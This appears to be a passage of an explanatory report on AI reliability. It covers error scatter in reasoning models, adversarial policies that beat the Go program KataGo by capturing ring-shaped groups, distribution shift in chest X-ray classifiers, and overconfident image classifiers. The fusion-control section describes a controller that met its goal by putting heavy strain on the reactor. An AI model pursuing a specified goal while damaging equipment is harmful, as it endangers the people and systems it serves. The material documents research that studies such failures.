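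Averaging several runs reduces the scatter. The researchers collected 320 answers per question from o4-mini and averaged them in groups of up to 32. As theory predicts, variance was inversely proportional to the number of answers averaged, and bias did not change. For the yes-or-no model with 80% accuracy, averaging four answers would cut the variance from 0.16 to 0.04 and the error from 0.20 to 0.08. Taking a majority vote among five answers would raise its accuracy from 80% to 94%. On questions the model usually gets wrong, a vote lowers accuracy because the right answers are usually outvoted. At 40% accuracy per answer, a vote among five is right 32% of the time. Neither method helps after an agent has taken an action it can't undo, such as sending a refund.

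### What scattered errors imply for future systems

Hägele and colleagues argue that if the errors of capable AI systems on long tasks are mostly scatter, their failures may look more like industrial accidents than the persistent, skilful pursuit of a wrong goal that many researchers worry about. They imagine an AI that tries to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, causing a meltdown. They still expect trouble when people train systems on a badly chosen goal and the systems pursue it consistently, and they want more research on that problem.

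The post *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, by RobertM, objects that this use of "incoherent" has little to do with the word's ordinary meaning. A system could make very few errors and still score close to 1 if variance accounted for nearly all of them. Such a system could still pursue long, harmful plans with great skill. RobertM also argues that the findings on model size are too mixed to support the claims based on them. In the Gemma 3 family, for example, incoherence fell as models got larger on four of five groups of questions. A separate post, *The hot mess paper conflates three distinct failure modes*, argues that the measure combines failures that have different causes and remedies.

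The team accepted part of this criticism and revised its summary to make clear that incoherence concerns only the make-up of errors. Sohl-Dickstein, a co-author of the paper, apologised for sloppy passages but defended the inference. He replied that if a system's errors are mostly scatter, a goal that nobody trained it to pursue will probably not stay the same from one run to the next, and that this is a better situation. He also argued that measured trends have often held from small models to very large ones, and said he trusts them more than thought experiments.

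That defence depends on whether the trend comes from the models or the formula, and Graham and colleagues found a problem in the formula. In the multiple-choice tests behind the main results on size, each run gives a single letter. The log-based calculation treats the model's most frequent answer as nearly its whole average. If that answer is correct, the bias is close to zero and all the error counts as variance. A model that is right eight times in nine scores 1.000, the maximum, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times in nine scores 0.125. A model that spreads its answers evenly over three options scores 0.940, less than the model that is right eight times in nine.

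Over a whole test, incoherence is roughly the number of answers that differ from the model's usual answer to the same question, divided by the number of wrong answers. Suppose a small model answers two questions ten times each. It gives the same wrong answer to the first question every time and gets the second right six times. Four of its 14 wrong answers differ from its usual answer, so its incoherence is 0.29. A larger model gets the first question right every time and the second right eight times. It differs from its usual answer half as often as the small model, but both of its wrong answers do so, and its incoherence is 1.

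Graham and colleagues re-analysed the original data with four other measures, such as how often two runs on the same question disagree. On the hardest fifth of the questions in one large test, all four measures were lower for the largest model than for the smallest in each of three model families. Larger models therefore varied less between runs, even where the original measure had shown rising incoherence. This result weakens the case for extrapolating from model size, but it matters less for the finding on reasoning length, which also appeared in programming tasks and in tests where the models gave a probability for each option instead of a single letter.

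Graham and colleagues also gave the 16 models that had answered the lightning question 175 short, unambiguous questions on matters where a sensible answerer would not be indifferent, such as whether it is fine to drive after four beers. They collected 20 answers to each question and had another language model group them by position, treating positions as different if no one person could sincerely hold both. The models took a single position in all 20 answers on 71% to 94% of the questions. Models given extra training on a narrow set of examples did much worse, so the test can detect inconsistency. It deliberately counts only glaring contradictions, and the researchers do not claim that it proves the leading models coherent.

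These steady answers are compatible with the unsteady agents that Rabanser and colleagues found, because an agent's task has many steps and small variations can add up. If an agent has a 99% chance of getting each of 50 steps right and cannot recover from a mistake, it will finish the task on 61% of runs, and its consistency will be about 0.04.

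## Go programs: surprising moves, expected wins and unexpected losses

The result of an agent's long task can be harder to predict than any single step. The reverse is often true of a strong game-playing program, where spectators can predict that it will win without being able to predict its moves. The board game Go is a famous example, and also shows how predictions of a win can fail. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on a grid of 19 by 19 lines. Adjacent stones of one colour form a group, which the opponent captures by occupying every empty point next to it. The player who controls more of the board at the end wins.

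### Move 37

In March 2016, DeepMind's program AlphaGo won four of five games in Seoul against Lee Sedol, who held 18 world titles. On move 37 of the second game, it played a shoulder hit, a standard type of move, on the fifth line from the edge. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026) reprints an interview in which David Silver of the AlphaGo team explains that Go players learn from a young age to play this move only on the third or fourth line. Some players thought the person operating AlphaGo had made a mistake, but the stone proved very well placed, and AlphaGo won the game.

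Google, DeepMind's owner, put the chance of a human playing the move at 1 in 10,000. The professional player Fan Hui, quoted by Google Arts & Culture, attributes this estimate to AlphaGo's own calculations. AlphaGo could estimate human play because its engineers had first trained one of its neural networks, the policy network, to imitate people. Google's blog post *AlphaGo* describes training on 30 million moves by human experts, after which the program predicted the human move 57% of the time. A second network, the value network, estimated who would win. AlphaGo then played thousands of games against itself and adjusted both networks by trial and error, which let it go beyond imitating people.

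The figure of 1 in 10,000 measures output novelty, or how far the move departed from human habits. It does not measure quality, since a beginner's blunder could be just as rare among experts. Google gives the same figure for Lee's move 78 in the fourth game, which led to AlphaGo's only loss. The figure also does not show how unpredictable AlphaGo's move was to every observer. An engineer who ran a copy of AlphaGo on the same position would have had a much better chance of guessing it than any spectator. Silver says that players now consider the move reasonable, so its novelty has worn off.

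### Predicting the win without the moves

Yudkowsky (2008), in *Belief in Intelligence*, asks what it means to believe that someone is a better player when one can't predict their moves. He imagines Garry Kasparov, a former world chess champion, playing a lesser grandmaster. Yudkowsky is too weak a player to tell their styles apart, so he would guess the same move for either man, whichever looks best to him. Yet he expects Kasparov to win. His belief that Kasparov is better shows up only in the probability he gives to final positions in which Kasparov has won.

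His other example is a friend who drives him to the airport through an unfamiliar city. He cannot predict each turn, but he can predict that they will reach the airport. This forecast starts from the goal, whereas most forecasts work forwards from the present, as when astronomers calculate the paths of planets. A commenter on the post points out that a thermostat allows the same kind of forecast. Someone who sets it to 20°C can predict the room's temperature without knowing when the heating will come on. The forecast therefore doesn't require a very intelligent system, only one that corrects for whatever happens along the way.

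Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* develops the argument with Deep Blue, the IBM program that beat Kasparov. Suppose a spectator assigns a probability to each of Deep Blue's possible moves on every turn, and an imaginary program, RandomBlue, draws its moves at random from those probabilities. The spectator's forecast of the next move is the same for both programs, but the spectator should expect Deep Blue to play far better. A move the spectator thought unlikely is probably a bad one if RandomBlue makes it, but if Deep Blue makes it, its search has probably found something better than any move the spectator had considered. By this reasoning, spectators who trusted AlphaGo's skill should have raised their estimate of its chance of winning after move 37.

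Arbital adds that anyone who could predict all of Deep Blue's moves could play as well as Deep Blue by making them. Yampolskiy (2019) presents a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a system smarter than humans. These claims are most convincing when the forecaster has to work out the moves unaided. A weak player with access to the program can still look up its reply to a position.

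Yudkowsky says his forecast assumes that his friend wants him to catch the flight, is a good enough planner, and knows the city. Predicting that a Go program will win similarly assumes that it has the goal the forecaster has in mind and that it plays well in the positions the game reaches. The assumption about skill is riskier in Go than on the road, because the opponent chooses half the moves and can steer the game towards positions the program handles badly.

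### A weak player that beat a superhuman program

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) tried to find such positions for KataGo, then the strongest publicly available Go program. KataGo combines a neural network with a search through possible continuations. The search is measured in visits, and a visit is roughly one position examined. Without search, KataGo plays about as well as one of Europe's top 100 players, and with 4,096 visits per move it is much stronger than any human.

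The researchers trained an opponent, called an adversary, solely to beat KataGo. The adversary's network started with random parameters and learned from games against fixed copies of KataGo, first old, weak versions and then the newest version with increasing amounts of search. When the adversary searched ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could not read or change KataGo's parameters, and it could make only legal moves.

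The first adversary won 99.9% of games against KataGo playing without search. A game of Go ends when both players pass, and the adversary set up positions in which KataGo passed while behind on points under the rules it had been trained on. The adversary then passed too and won. When the researchers barred KataGo from passing while a pass could still affect the result, the adversary lost all 1,000 games against it.

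They then trained a second adversary against the modified program, using about 14% as much computing as it took to train KataGo. This adversary gets KataGo to form a large ring of stones, which the researchers call a cyclic group, and then captures the whole ring. It also beat the version of KataGo without the passing block.

| KataGo's search per move | Passing block | Games | Adversary's win rate |
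|---|---|---|---|
| None | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| None | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1 million visits | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits | No | 50 | 72% |

The last two rates come from only 50 games each, so either could be off by more than ten percentage points. More search clearly helps KataGo, but 10 million visits take over an hour per move even on an expensive home computer.

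The adversary beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs, but amateurs beat the adversary, which plays Go badly. No ranking of players by overall strength could predict all three results.

Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert on the research team, learned the method by studying the adversary's games. Without help from a computer, he won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public Go server. He won even after giving it a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. He also beat KataGo and another program, Leela Zero, when each used 100,000 visits per move. Other people have since used the method against several more programs. People can therefore understand and exploit the weakness, which does not depend on one memorised sequence of moves.

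### What KataGo misjudged

KataGo's network also estimates its chance of winning. In games it lost to the ring method, this estimate typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. The adversary's estimates were less confident and changed more slowly. KataGo evaluated the decisive positions more accurately when it searched more, which fits the adversary's falling win rates in the table.

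Wang and colleagues looked for where the error arose by comparing the network's internal activity on two positions that differed by a single stone, one with a closed ring and one without. The activity was similar up to the 25th layer, but a few channels in the 26th differed strongly. Later training on ring positions changed the same channels. This suggests these channels are involved in the misjudgement, though it doesn't explain what they compute. KataGo's developer, David Wu, proposed that the network had learned a local method for judging whether a group is safe from capture, and that this method fails on larger groups.

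### Attempts at repair

From December 2022, KataGo's developers started 0.08% of its practice games from ring positions. By May 2023, the newest network beat the original adversary in all 50 test games, using only 32 visits per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the improved networks. Still by capturing rings, it won 47% of 400 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move and 17.5% of 40 games when KataGo used 100,000.

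Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later KataGo networks that had received over twice as much of this training. A retrained ring adversary won 65% of games against the December 2023 network at 4,096 visits. Another adversary used a different attack, in which KataGo needlessly gives away two stones and then cannot recapture because the rules forbid repeating an earlier board position. This adversary won 91% of games at 512 visits, after training with 6% of the computing used to train KataGo. Wu added examples of both attacks to KataGo's training, but a new ring adversary won 56% of games against the May 2024 network even at 65,536 visits.

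The researchers also tried their own repair over nine rounds. In each round they trained KataGo against the latest adversary, then trained the adversary against the improved KataGo. The final KataGo beat the adversaries from earlier rounds in nearly every game when it used some search, but the adversary from the last round won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. The researchers then trained a new adversary that had never played the intermediate versions, using less than 5% of the defender's computing. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096 visits, so the repair did make it harder to attack KataGo with little computing. The rings in these attacks differed in size, position and the stones inside them. Human players find all of them about equally easy to defend against, but learning to handle one did not reliably prepare KataGo for the next.

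Finally, Tseng and colleagues trained a Go program with a vision transformer instead of the convolutional network that strong programs generally use. Convolutional networks combine information from neighbouring points layer by layer, so they might have difficulty recognising a large ring, whereas a vision transformer can relate distant points directly. The researchers estimated that their program played at the level of the best humans with 32,768 visits, but an adversary adapted to it won 78% of games when it used 65,536 visits. Convolution is therefore not the whole cause, although a much deeper transformer or another design might still avoid the problem.

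### Why self-play missed the rings

With convolution largely ruled out, Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause. KataGo learned almost entirely from games against itself. This tends to remove weaknesses that are easy to find, because when one side wins with a trick, later training teaches the other side to respond. But the same network plays both sides. If it rates a ring as safe, the side that could capture the ring rarely tries, and the side that owns it rarely defends it. The ring survives and its owner often wins, which appears to confirm the rating, so millions more games of this kind may not correct the error. Nobody has shown that exactly this happened in KataGo's training, but it would explain why unrelated programs trained by self-play share the weakness.

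It also explains why a high average win rate is so little help here. If w(o) is KataGo's win rate against opponent o, and D is the usual mix of opponents, then

average performance = 𝔼[ w(o) ] for o drawn from D

worst-case performance = min over o of w(o)

Suppose a ring trap arises in one ordinary game in 10,000 and KataGo loses every such game. Its average win rate falls by only 0.01 percentage points, too little to notice in any normal test. An opponent who creates the trap in every game can still win nearly all of them. At 4,096 visits, KataGo won 2.7% of its games against the ring adversary, so its worst-case win rate is at most 2.7%, and some undiscovered opponent may do even better against it.

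The results were still highly predictable to anyone who knew the opponent. A forecaster who gave the adversary a 97.3% chance of winning at 4,096 visits would have an expected Brier score of about 0.026. A forecaster who trusted KataGo's reputation and gave KataGo a 99% chance of winning would have an expected score of about 0.95, close to the worst possible.

Tseng and colleagues argue that Go should be a favourable case for robustness, meaning good worst-case performance, because the programs are far stronger than people, each turn allows a limited set of moves, and the training already consists of contests. If robustness is this hard in Go, they expect it to be harder in the open-ended world. Wang and colleagues allow that Go programs may instead be unusually vulnerable. Both teams found that defending against any one fixed attack took little computing, and in the nine-round experiment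 the attacks took 18 times as much computing as the defences. It might therefore help to find ways of generating varied attacks with less computing, or to train against a whole population of different opponents. For someone who uses KataGo to review ordinary games, average performance still matters more. The worst case matters when an opponent is looking for weaknesses, although a system can also meet unfamiliar situations by accident, such as when a hospital buys a new scanner.

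### Welcome and unwelcome surprises

In Go, the program's goal and its users' goal are nearly the same. In other settings, a system can achieve what its designers specified and still surprise them unpleasantly. The 26 accounts of surprising behaviour in *AI Finds A Way* show why researchers welcomed some surprises and not others. Dharna and colleagues chose the accounts for being surprising, so the collection does not show how common such behaviour is.

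In 2014, the physicist Mario Krenn wrote a program that assembled virtual optics experiments at random and saved useful arrangements as building blocks for later ones. He wanted new ways to entangle photons, or link them so that measurements on one are correlated with measurements on the others. Krenn gave the program two crystals, each able to produce a pair of photons with three possible shared states, and assumed that the result could have at most 3 × 3 = 9 dimensions. A week later, the program had found one with ten. It had arranged the light paths so that nobody could tell which crystal the photons came from, which added the extra dimension. Dharna and colleagues report that the program had rediscovered a technique from the early 1990s that Krenn did not know and that nobody had applied to this kind of entanglement. The result led him to a link between quantum experiments and graph theory,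 the mathematics of networks, and several laboratories have since observed some of the effects that this link predicted. Krenn had time to study the strange result because the program had only simulated the experiment.

There was less room for surprises in a fusion experiment in Switzerland, where researchers trained a neural network to control the magnetic coils that hold hot plasma in place inside a reactor. The network kept the plasma stable for two seconds, which the physicists had thought impossible, but it did so partly by using coils meant for another purpose in a way that put heavy mechanical strain on the machine. A forecast that the controller would achieve its specified goal would have been correct, but that goal did not include protecting the reactor. The physicists agreed that the strategy was new and asked the team never to use it again. The team removed those coils from the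 network's control and retrained it, and the new version kept the plasma stable without the strain.

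## Chest X-ray models moved to a new hospital

The fusion controller reached its specified goal in a way the physicists did not want. A medical classifier can similarly get a high test score by using clues that have little to do with disease. If it relies on a clue that exists only in the hospitals that supplied its training images, it will do worse elsewhere, and testing it on more images from the same hospitals will not reveal the problem.

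### The hospital as a clue to pneumonia

*Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) reports a study of 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of care providers in Indiana. The share of images labelled as pneumonia was 34.2% at Mount Sinai, 1.2% at the NIH and 1.0% in Indiana. The researchers trained convolutional networks on X-rays of patients from the NIH, from Mount Sinai or from both. They tested the networks on X-rays of other patients from those two places and on all the Indiana images.

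They measured accuracy by the AUC, a measure of discrimination. It is the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen image with pneumonia a higher score than a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

| Training images | AUC at the NIH | AUC at Mount Sinai | AUC on both pooled | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.695 | 0.773 | 0.725 |
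| Mount Sinai | 0.717 | 0.802 | 0.862 | 0.756 |
| Both | 0.733 | 0.805 | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The model trained on images from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on the pooled test images. Within each hospital, however, it did about as well as the model trained on that hospital alone. The pooled score was so high because the hospitals had very different rates of pneumonia. About 91% of the pneumonia images came from Mount Sinai, and about 80% of the images without pneumonia came from the NIH. Ranking every Mount Sinai patient as more likely to have pneumonia than every NIH patient, without using the X-rays, therefore gave an AUC of 0.861.

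The same model's AUC in Indiana was 0.815 (95% confidence interval 0.745 to 0.885), based on only 39 pneumonia cases. Pooling the data made the home score a poor predictor of the Indiana score, but it did not make the model worse for Indiana, where its AUC was still the highest of the three models.

A separate network, trained to identify which hospital an image came from, was right for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai images. It could use the metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right, but most regions of an image were enough without it. Another network distinguished images from Mount Sinai's inpatient wards and its emergency department with no errors in 6,254 images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored one department's images with inverted colours, which the researchers noticed only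 when they looked through the images by hand. Pneumonia was more common on the wards, so even a model built for one hospital could use these differences to predict pneumonia.

To test whether the pneumonia model used the hospital as a clue, Zech and colleagues built training sets of 20,000 patients, half from Mount Sinai and half from the NIH. In every set, 5% of all patients had pneumonia. When both hospitals had the same rate, the AUC was 0.739 at those hospitals and 0.732 in Indiana. When Mount Sinai had a rate of 9.9% and the NIH 0.1%, the AUC rose to 0.899 at those hospitals and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The researchers had changed only how the disease was divided between the hospitals, so this is strong evidence that the model had learned to use the hospital as a clue.

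### What happens when a marker stops working

Researchers call such a rule a shortcut, and they call the association it relies on a spurious correlation. Suppose 1,000 training images come from 500 patients with a disease and 500 without. A marker appears on 450 of the diseased patients' images and on 50 of the others, so a model that uses only the marker is right on 90% of the training images. Suppose a model that uses only the lungs is right on 80% of images at any hospital. At a new hospital, the marker appears on half the images in each group. The marker model's accuracy falls to 50%, the same as guessing, while the lung model's stays at 80%.

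A model with access to both clues can still fail at the new hospital. If the two clues err independently, the marker is right and the lungs are misleading in 0.9 × 0.2 = 18% of training images, while the reverse holds in only 0.1 × 0.8 = 8%. The best yes-or-no rule for the training hospital therefore follows the marker whenever the clues disagree. This rule scores 90% there and 50% at the new hospital, and more images from the training hospital would only reinforce it. Models also learn shortcuts in easy tasks where they could succeed without them. *Understanding the Failure Modes of Out-of-Distribution Generalization* (Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur, 2020) traces this to two kinds of skew, geometric and statistical, that a spurious correlation creates in the training data.

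According to *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning* (2024), researchers typically call a correlation spurious when it fails to hold in new data. But a correlation can hold in new data and still be useless for diagnosis. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a chest tube, so many X-rays labelled "collapsed lung" show a tube. A model that detects tubes could pass a test at another hospital, where doctors also use them. Zech and colleagues warn that in an emergency department, such a model might miss patients who have not yet been treated. A test at a new hospital is therefore informative only if its images come from patients at the same stage of care as those the model will see.

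### Equal scores at home, different results elsewhere

In the marker example, every team that trained on those images and aimed for the best score would end up with a model that had the same fault. In a real case, a skin-cancer model relied on the ink doctors had used to mark suspicious lesions. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* (D'Amour, Heller and colleagues, 2020) describes a different problem. A training procedure is underspecified if it can return many models that do equally well on held-out data from the training distribution. These models may behave very differently on other data, and their scores on the held-out data are no basis for choosing between them.

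Suppose a model's forecast is w₁x₁ + w₂x₂, where x₁ records a sign of disease in the lungs and x₂ records the marker. If the two are equal on every training image, any weights that add up to 1 give the same forecasts at the original hospital. At a new hospital, an image with the lung sign but no marker gets a forecast of w₁, which may be 0, 1 or anything in between. The random starting values of the parameters may determine w₁.

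D'Amour and colleagues trained ten networks to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. The networks differed only in the random starting values for the last stage of training. Their AUCs varied more on photographs from a type of camera absent from the training data than on the standard test. Two of the networks were almost equally well calibrated on each of the four familiar camera types, but their calibration clearly differed on the unfamiliar one. In another experiment, with 50 networks trained on ordinary photographs, the standard deviation of accuracy was 0.1 percentage points on the standard test and 2.4 points on heavily pixelated copies of the test photographs.

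*A Modular Diabetic Retinopathy Analysis Framework for Lesion Segmentation and Severity Grading* (2026), a more recent eye-disease study, shows the same pattern. Four training runs that differed in their random seed agreed with the reference grades at 0.882 ± 0.009 on familiar data, where 1 is perfect agreement, and at 0.410 ± 0.057 on another dataset. The average fell by about half and the spread was about six times as large, so a hospital in the second setting would have had trouble predicting how poorly its copy of the model would perform.

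### What can change between hospitals

*Causality matters in medical imaging* (Castro and colleagues, 2020) points out that if nothing is known about how two hospitals differ, a model trained at one could perform arbitrarily poorly at the other. Knowing what has changed makes its performance there easier to predict.

A new scanner or an older group of patients changes the inputs. This is covariate shift, the same problem that occurred when the digit reader was used on French mail. The effect on a fixed model depends on whether the change affects the features the model uses. *Agentic systems in computational pathology* (2026) notes that a large covariate shift can be harmless, so the size of the change is a poor guide to its effect.

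A change in how common the disease is, called prevalence shift, can be extreme. In *Multi-site validation of an interpretable model to analyze breast masses* (2025), 36 of 78 test cases from Duke University were malignant, compared with 27 of 103 from Emory University and 447 of 449 from a third source. If diseased patients look alike everywhere, and healthy ones do too, a fixed model keeps its AUC, but its results mean something else. Take a model that detects 90% of cases and clears 90% of healthy patients. Where 34% of patients are ill, as at Mount Sinai, 82% of its alarms are correct. Where 1% are ill, only 8% are. Its probabilities need correcting as well:

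new odds = old odds × (odds of disease at the new hospital / odds of disease at the old one)

A forecast of 50% at the first hospital should become about 2% at the second. This correction requires only the disease rate at each hospital, not a new model.

The link between image and diagnosis can also change, which is called concept shift. Mount Sinai's labels counted an X-ray as positive if the radiologist had mentioned pneumonia as a possibility, a looser standard than the other two sources used. The same image could therefore be positive at Mount Sinai and negative in Indiana, and no fixed model that sees only the image can be right in both places. The marker that stopped working is also an example of concept shift, because someone who saw only the marker should give a 90% chance of disease at the first hospital and 50% at the second. Engineers generally need labelled images from the new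 hospital to correct for concept shift.

*Agentic systems in computational pathology* cites work by Roschewitz and colleagues in which treating a covariate shift as a prevalence shift led to the wrong recalibration and made the model's probabilities worse. Suppose a new scanner produces cloudier images, so the model reports more pneumonia. An engineer who concludes that pneumonia has become more common will raise probabilities that were already too high.

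### Accuracy along a line

Despite these failures, a model's accuracy in its original setting is often an excellent predictor of its accuracy in a new one, as Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) found in *Accuracy on the Line*. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple classical methods to large neural networks, and compared each model's accuracy on data like its training data with its accuracy on shifted data, such as satellite images from later years or wildlife camera images from new places. Accuracy on the shifted data was usually lower, but when the two accuracies were plotted against each other on a suitable scale, the models lay close to a straight line. For 219 models tested on a re-collected version of ImageNet, a standard set of photographs, the line accounted for 99.6% of the variation. Training a model for longer or on more data of the same kind moved it along the line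 but rarely off it.

The scale is the probit, Φ⁻¹, which converts an accuracy into a position on the bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. Miller and colleagues proved that a line appears in a simple case with two bell-shaped classes and a linear classifier:

Φ⁻¹(shifted accuracy) ≈ (α/γ) × Φ⁻¹(familiar accuracy)

Here α is the factor by which the shift multiplies the distance between the classes, and γ is the factor by which it multiplies the noise. If α/γ is 0.7, a model with 90% accuracy on the original data will have about 82% on the shifted data, and one with 95% will have about 88%.

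The proof also allows the classes to move in another direction, provided that this direction is random and unrelated to what the models have learned. With thousands of dimensions, moving in a random direction has almost no effect on any particular model. The line can fail to hold if an adversary who knows the models chooses the direction. A hospital that does not use the familiar marker would also change the feature that the models rely on, though unintentionally.

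One of the clearest exceptions Miller and colleagues found involved models trained on images of tissue samples to detect breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes. They tested the models on slides from a hospital that had not supplied training data, where staining and imaging differed. Models with 95% accuracy on slides from the same source as their training data ranged from about 50% to 95% accuracy at the new hospital. Averaging each kind of model over ten training runs did not remove the variation.

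### Better on average and worse for most patients

Teney, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-World Datasets*, reported cases in which models that did better on familiar data did worse on shifted data. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) later argued, in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, that such reversals can go unnoticed in test sets where the two accuracies appear to rise together. They trained 1,800 models on images from four collections to tell X-rays with any abnormal finding from those with none, then tested them on images from a fifth. Across all 71,433 new images, accuracy on familiar data and accuracy on the new data had a correlation of 0.86.

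The researchers then searched for images on which the correlation was reversed. Their program gave each image a weight and adjusted the weights to make the correlation as negative as possible for a subset of a chosen size. It found 55,000 X-rays, more than three-quarters of the new images, on which the correlation was −0.60. The researchers measured this correlation on models that were not used in the search, so the subset does not merely reflect quirks of the models used to find it. The correlation stayed strongly positive on random subsets and was near zero on the images that models most often got wrong, so difficulty alone does not explain the reversal.

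Both findings can be true of the same images because an average combines large and small differences. In an invented example, model A has 90% accuracy at the original hospital and model B has 80%.

| Model | Correct among 750 patients in one group | Correct among 250 others | Correct among all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 525 (70%) | 240 (96%) | 765 (76.5%) |
| B | 540 (72%) | 185 (74%) | 725 (72.5%) |

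Model A is slightly worse for three-quarters of the patients but much better for the rest, so it is better overall, as the line predicts. A hospital that can use only one model for everybody and counts all errors equally should still choose A.

Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi, the group's leader, as saying that the best model on average "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". The percentages are the sizes of the largest subsets on which accuracy had a correlation of about −0.3 or lower with accuracy on the original data, from 6% for a collection of sketches to 75% for the X-rays. The quotation is stronger than this measurement supports, because at a correlation of −0.3, accuracy on the original data accounts for only 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset. Better models tend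 to do somewhat worse on the subset, but the ranking is far from reversed. The preprint's summary states that the line "is often an artifact" of combining different kinds of images, whereas the conference version by Salaudeen and colleagues says "can be".

The subsets are also hard to recognise without the search, which needs correct labels and hundreds or thousands of models. The models that did better overall did worse on patients with certain conditions of the pleura, the lining around the lungs. But 68% of the selected X-rays were labelled with such conditions, compared with 61% of the full set, and this difference is too small for a doctor to tell which patients are at risk. The reversal also did not appear in general models that handle both images and text and had no special training for the task. Their correlation on the X-ray subset was 0.94. Salaudeen and colleagues do not take this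 as proof of robustness, since such models may have seen all of these public images in training, or none.

### What local tests, monitoring and retraining achieve

Some recent models perform almost as well at a new hospital. *Resolution-dependent self-supervised transfer in chest radiograph classification* (2026) reports that five versions of a chest X-ray model lost 0.9 to 2.7 percentage points of AUC on images from other institutions. Those are averages, so some patients may have seen larger losses. Losses were much larger in mammography. *Cross-Sensor and Cross-Population Generalization of Deep Learning Models for Digital Mammography* (2026), which covers four countries, reports that AUC fell by 20 to 30 percentage points when models were used in a new setting, enough to make a useful model nearly useless. Performance can also vary within one institution. *Impact of retraining and data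 partitions on the generalizability* (Shenouda, Whitney and colleagues, 2024) reports that a COVID-19 model had an AUC of 0.76 on one set of X-rays and 0.67 on a second set from the same institution, collected over a longer period.

A local test can find such losses before they affect patients, especially if it reports each condition separately, because an average can hide poor performance on one condition. *AI-Assisted Chest X-Ray Interpretation in Resource-Limited Settings* (2026) describes a test on 1,092 X-rays before a clinical trial. The software detected every collapsed lung but only 55% of cases of atelectasis, in which part of a lung loses air.

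Recalibrating a model on local images takes little effort but, like translating the teacher's forecasts, doesn't change how the model ranks cases. In the 2026 eye-disease study, the ranking was worse on the new dataset, with AUC falling from 0.984 to 0.795. The share of patients needing referral whom the model detected fell from 92.7% to 35.0%. Recalibration raised agreement with the reference grades from 0.455 to only 0.583, compared with 0.873 on the original dataset.

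Retraining can do more, though the largest recent study used patient records instead of images. *Detecting and Remediating Harmful Data Shifts for the Responsible Deployment* (Subasri, Krishnan and colleagues, 2025) describes a model trained to predict death within two weeks, using data from 143,049 patients at seven Toronto hospitals. Waiting for outcomes would delay any warning, so the team's monitor uses a statistical test to compare the model's recent outputs with its earlier ones. It detected shifts between types of hospital and after changes in the number of certain blood tests. It found no shift for the COVID-19 period as a whole, but it detected one in April 2020, during the first wave, when it used 14-day windows.

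Updating the model whenever the monitor detected a shift worked better than updating it at fixed intervals or leaving it unchanged during the pandemic. More data did not always help, because longer training periods made the model lose what it had learned before, and adding data from community hospitals made it worse at academic ones. The researchers simulated these updates on past records, so the results are not yet evidence that patients benefit.

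A monitor of this kind detects changes but doesn't show whether they are harmful. *Detectable, Task-Relevant, or Harmful?* (Badea, Rotaru and colleagues, 2026) draws this distinction for chest X-rays, where a new scanner might trigger an alarm without affecting any diagnosis. The monitor can also miss harm, because a model that is confidently wrong may produce the same mix of outputs as before, so someone still has to check the model's answers against the correct diagnoses.

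Hospitals do little systematic monitoring. *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)* (2026) describes current monitoring in radiology as often manual and reactive, relying on informal complaints and occasional audits. The Mayo Clinic has put 17 of its own radiology algorithms into use since 2019. According to *State of the AI* (Cook, Klug and colleagues, 2026), it has only recently increased its focus on monitoring them.

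The need is greatest where no radiologist looks at the image. *Autonomous reporting of 'normal' chest X-rays by artificial intelligence* (2026) suggests that radiologists re-read a random selection of the X-rays that the software has passed as normal. If 1% of those are abnormal, and the radiologists recognise them, re-reading 300 gives a 95% chance of finding at least one. But if the errors are concentrated in a group that makes up 2% of patients, the 300 images will include only about six from that group. To measure the error rate in that group, the hospital would have to identify those patients and then re-read a separate, larger sample of their X-rays.

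## Image classifiers that are confident about unfamiliar pictures

A chest X-ray model moved to a new hospital still receives chest X-rays, so one of its possible answers is right. But a classifier can also receive a picture that belongs to none of its classes, such as a Cyrillic letter given to the digit reader. Every possible answer is then wrong, and low confidence would be the only warning. Whether that warning appears depends on how the network calculates confidence and how the picture differs from the training data.

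### From scores to probabilities

A classifier computes a score f_k for each class k and turns the scores into probabilities with the softmax function, p_k = exp(f_k) / Σ_j exp(f_j), as a language model does for its tokens at a temperature of 1. The classifier's confidence is the largest of these probabilities. As with the digit reader, the probabilities always add up to 1 over the known classes, so the classifier can't assign any probability to a picture belonging to none of them.

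Softmax also discards the overall level of the scores. A cat-and-dog classifier with a score of 10 for "cat" and 8 for "dog" is 88% confident of a cat, and it would be equally confident if the scores were −90 and −92. Even if a picture of an aeroplane made both scores much lower, the probabilities would not show it.

Confidence can also be highest where there are no training data. Suppose a classifier has a single number x as its input, its scores for two classes are 2x and x, and all its training examples lie between −1 and 1. For positive x, its confidence is

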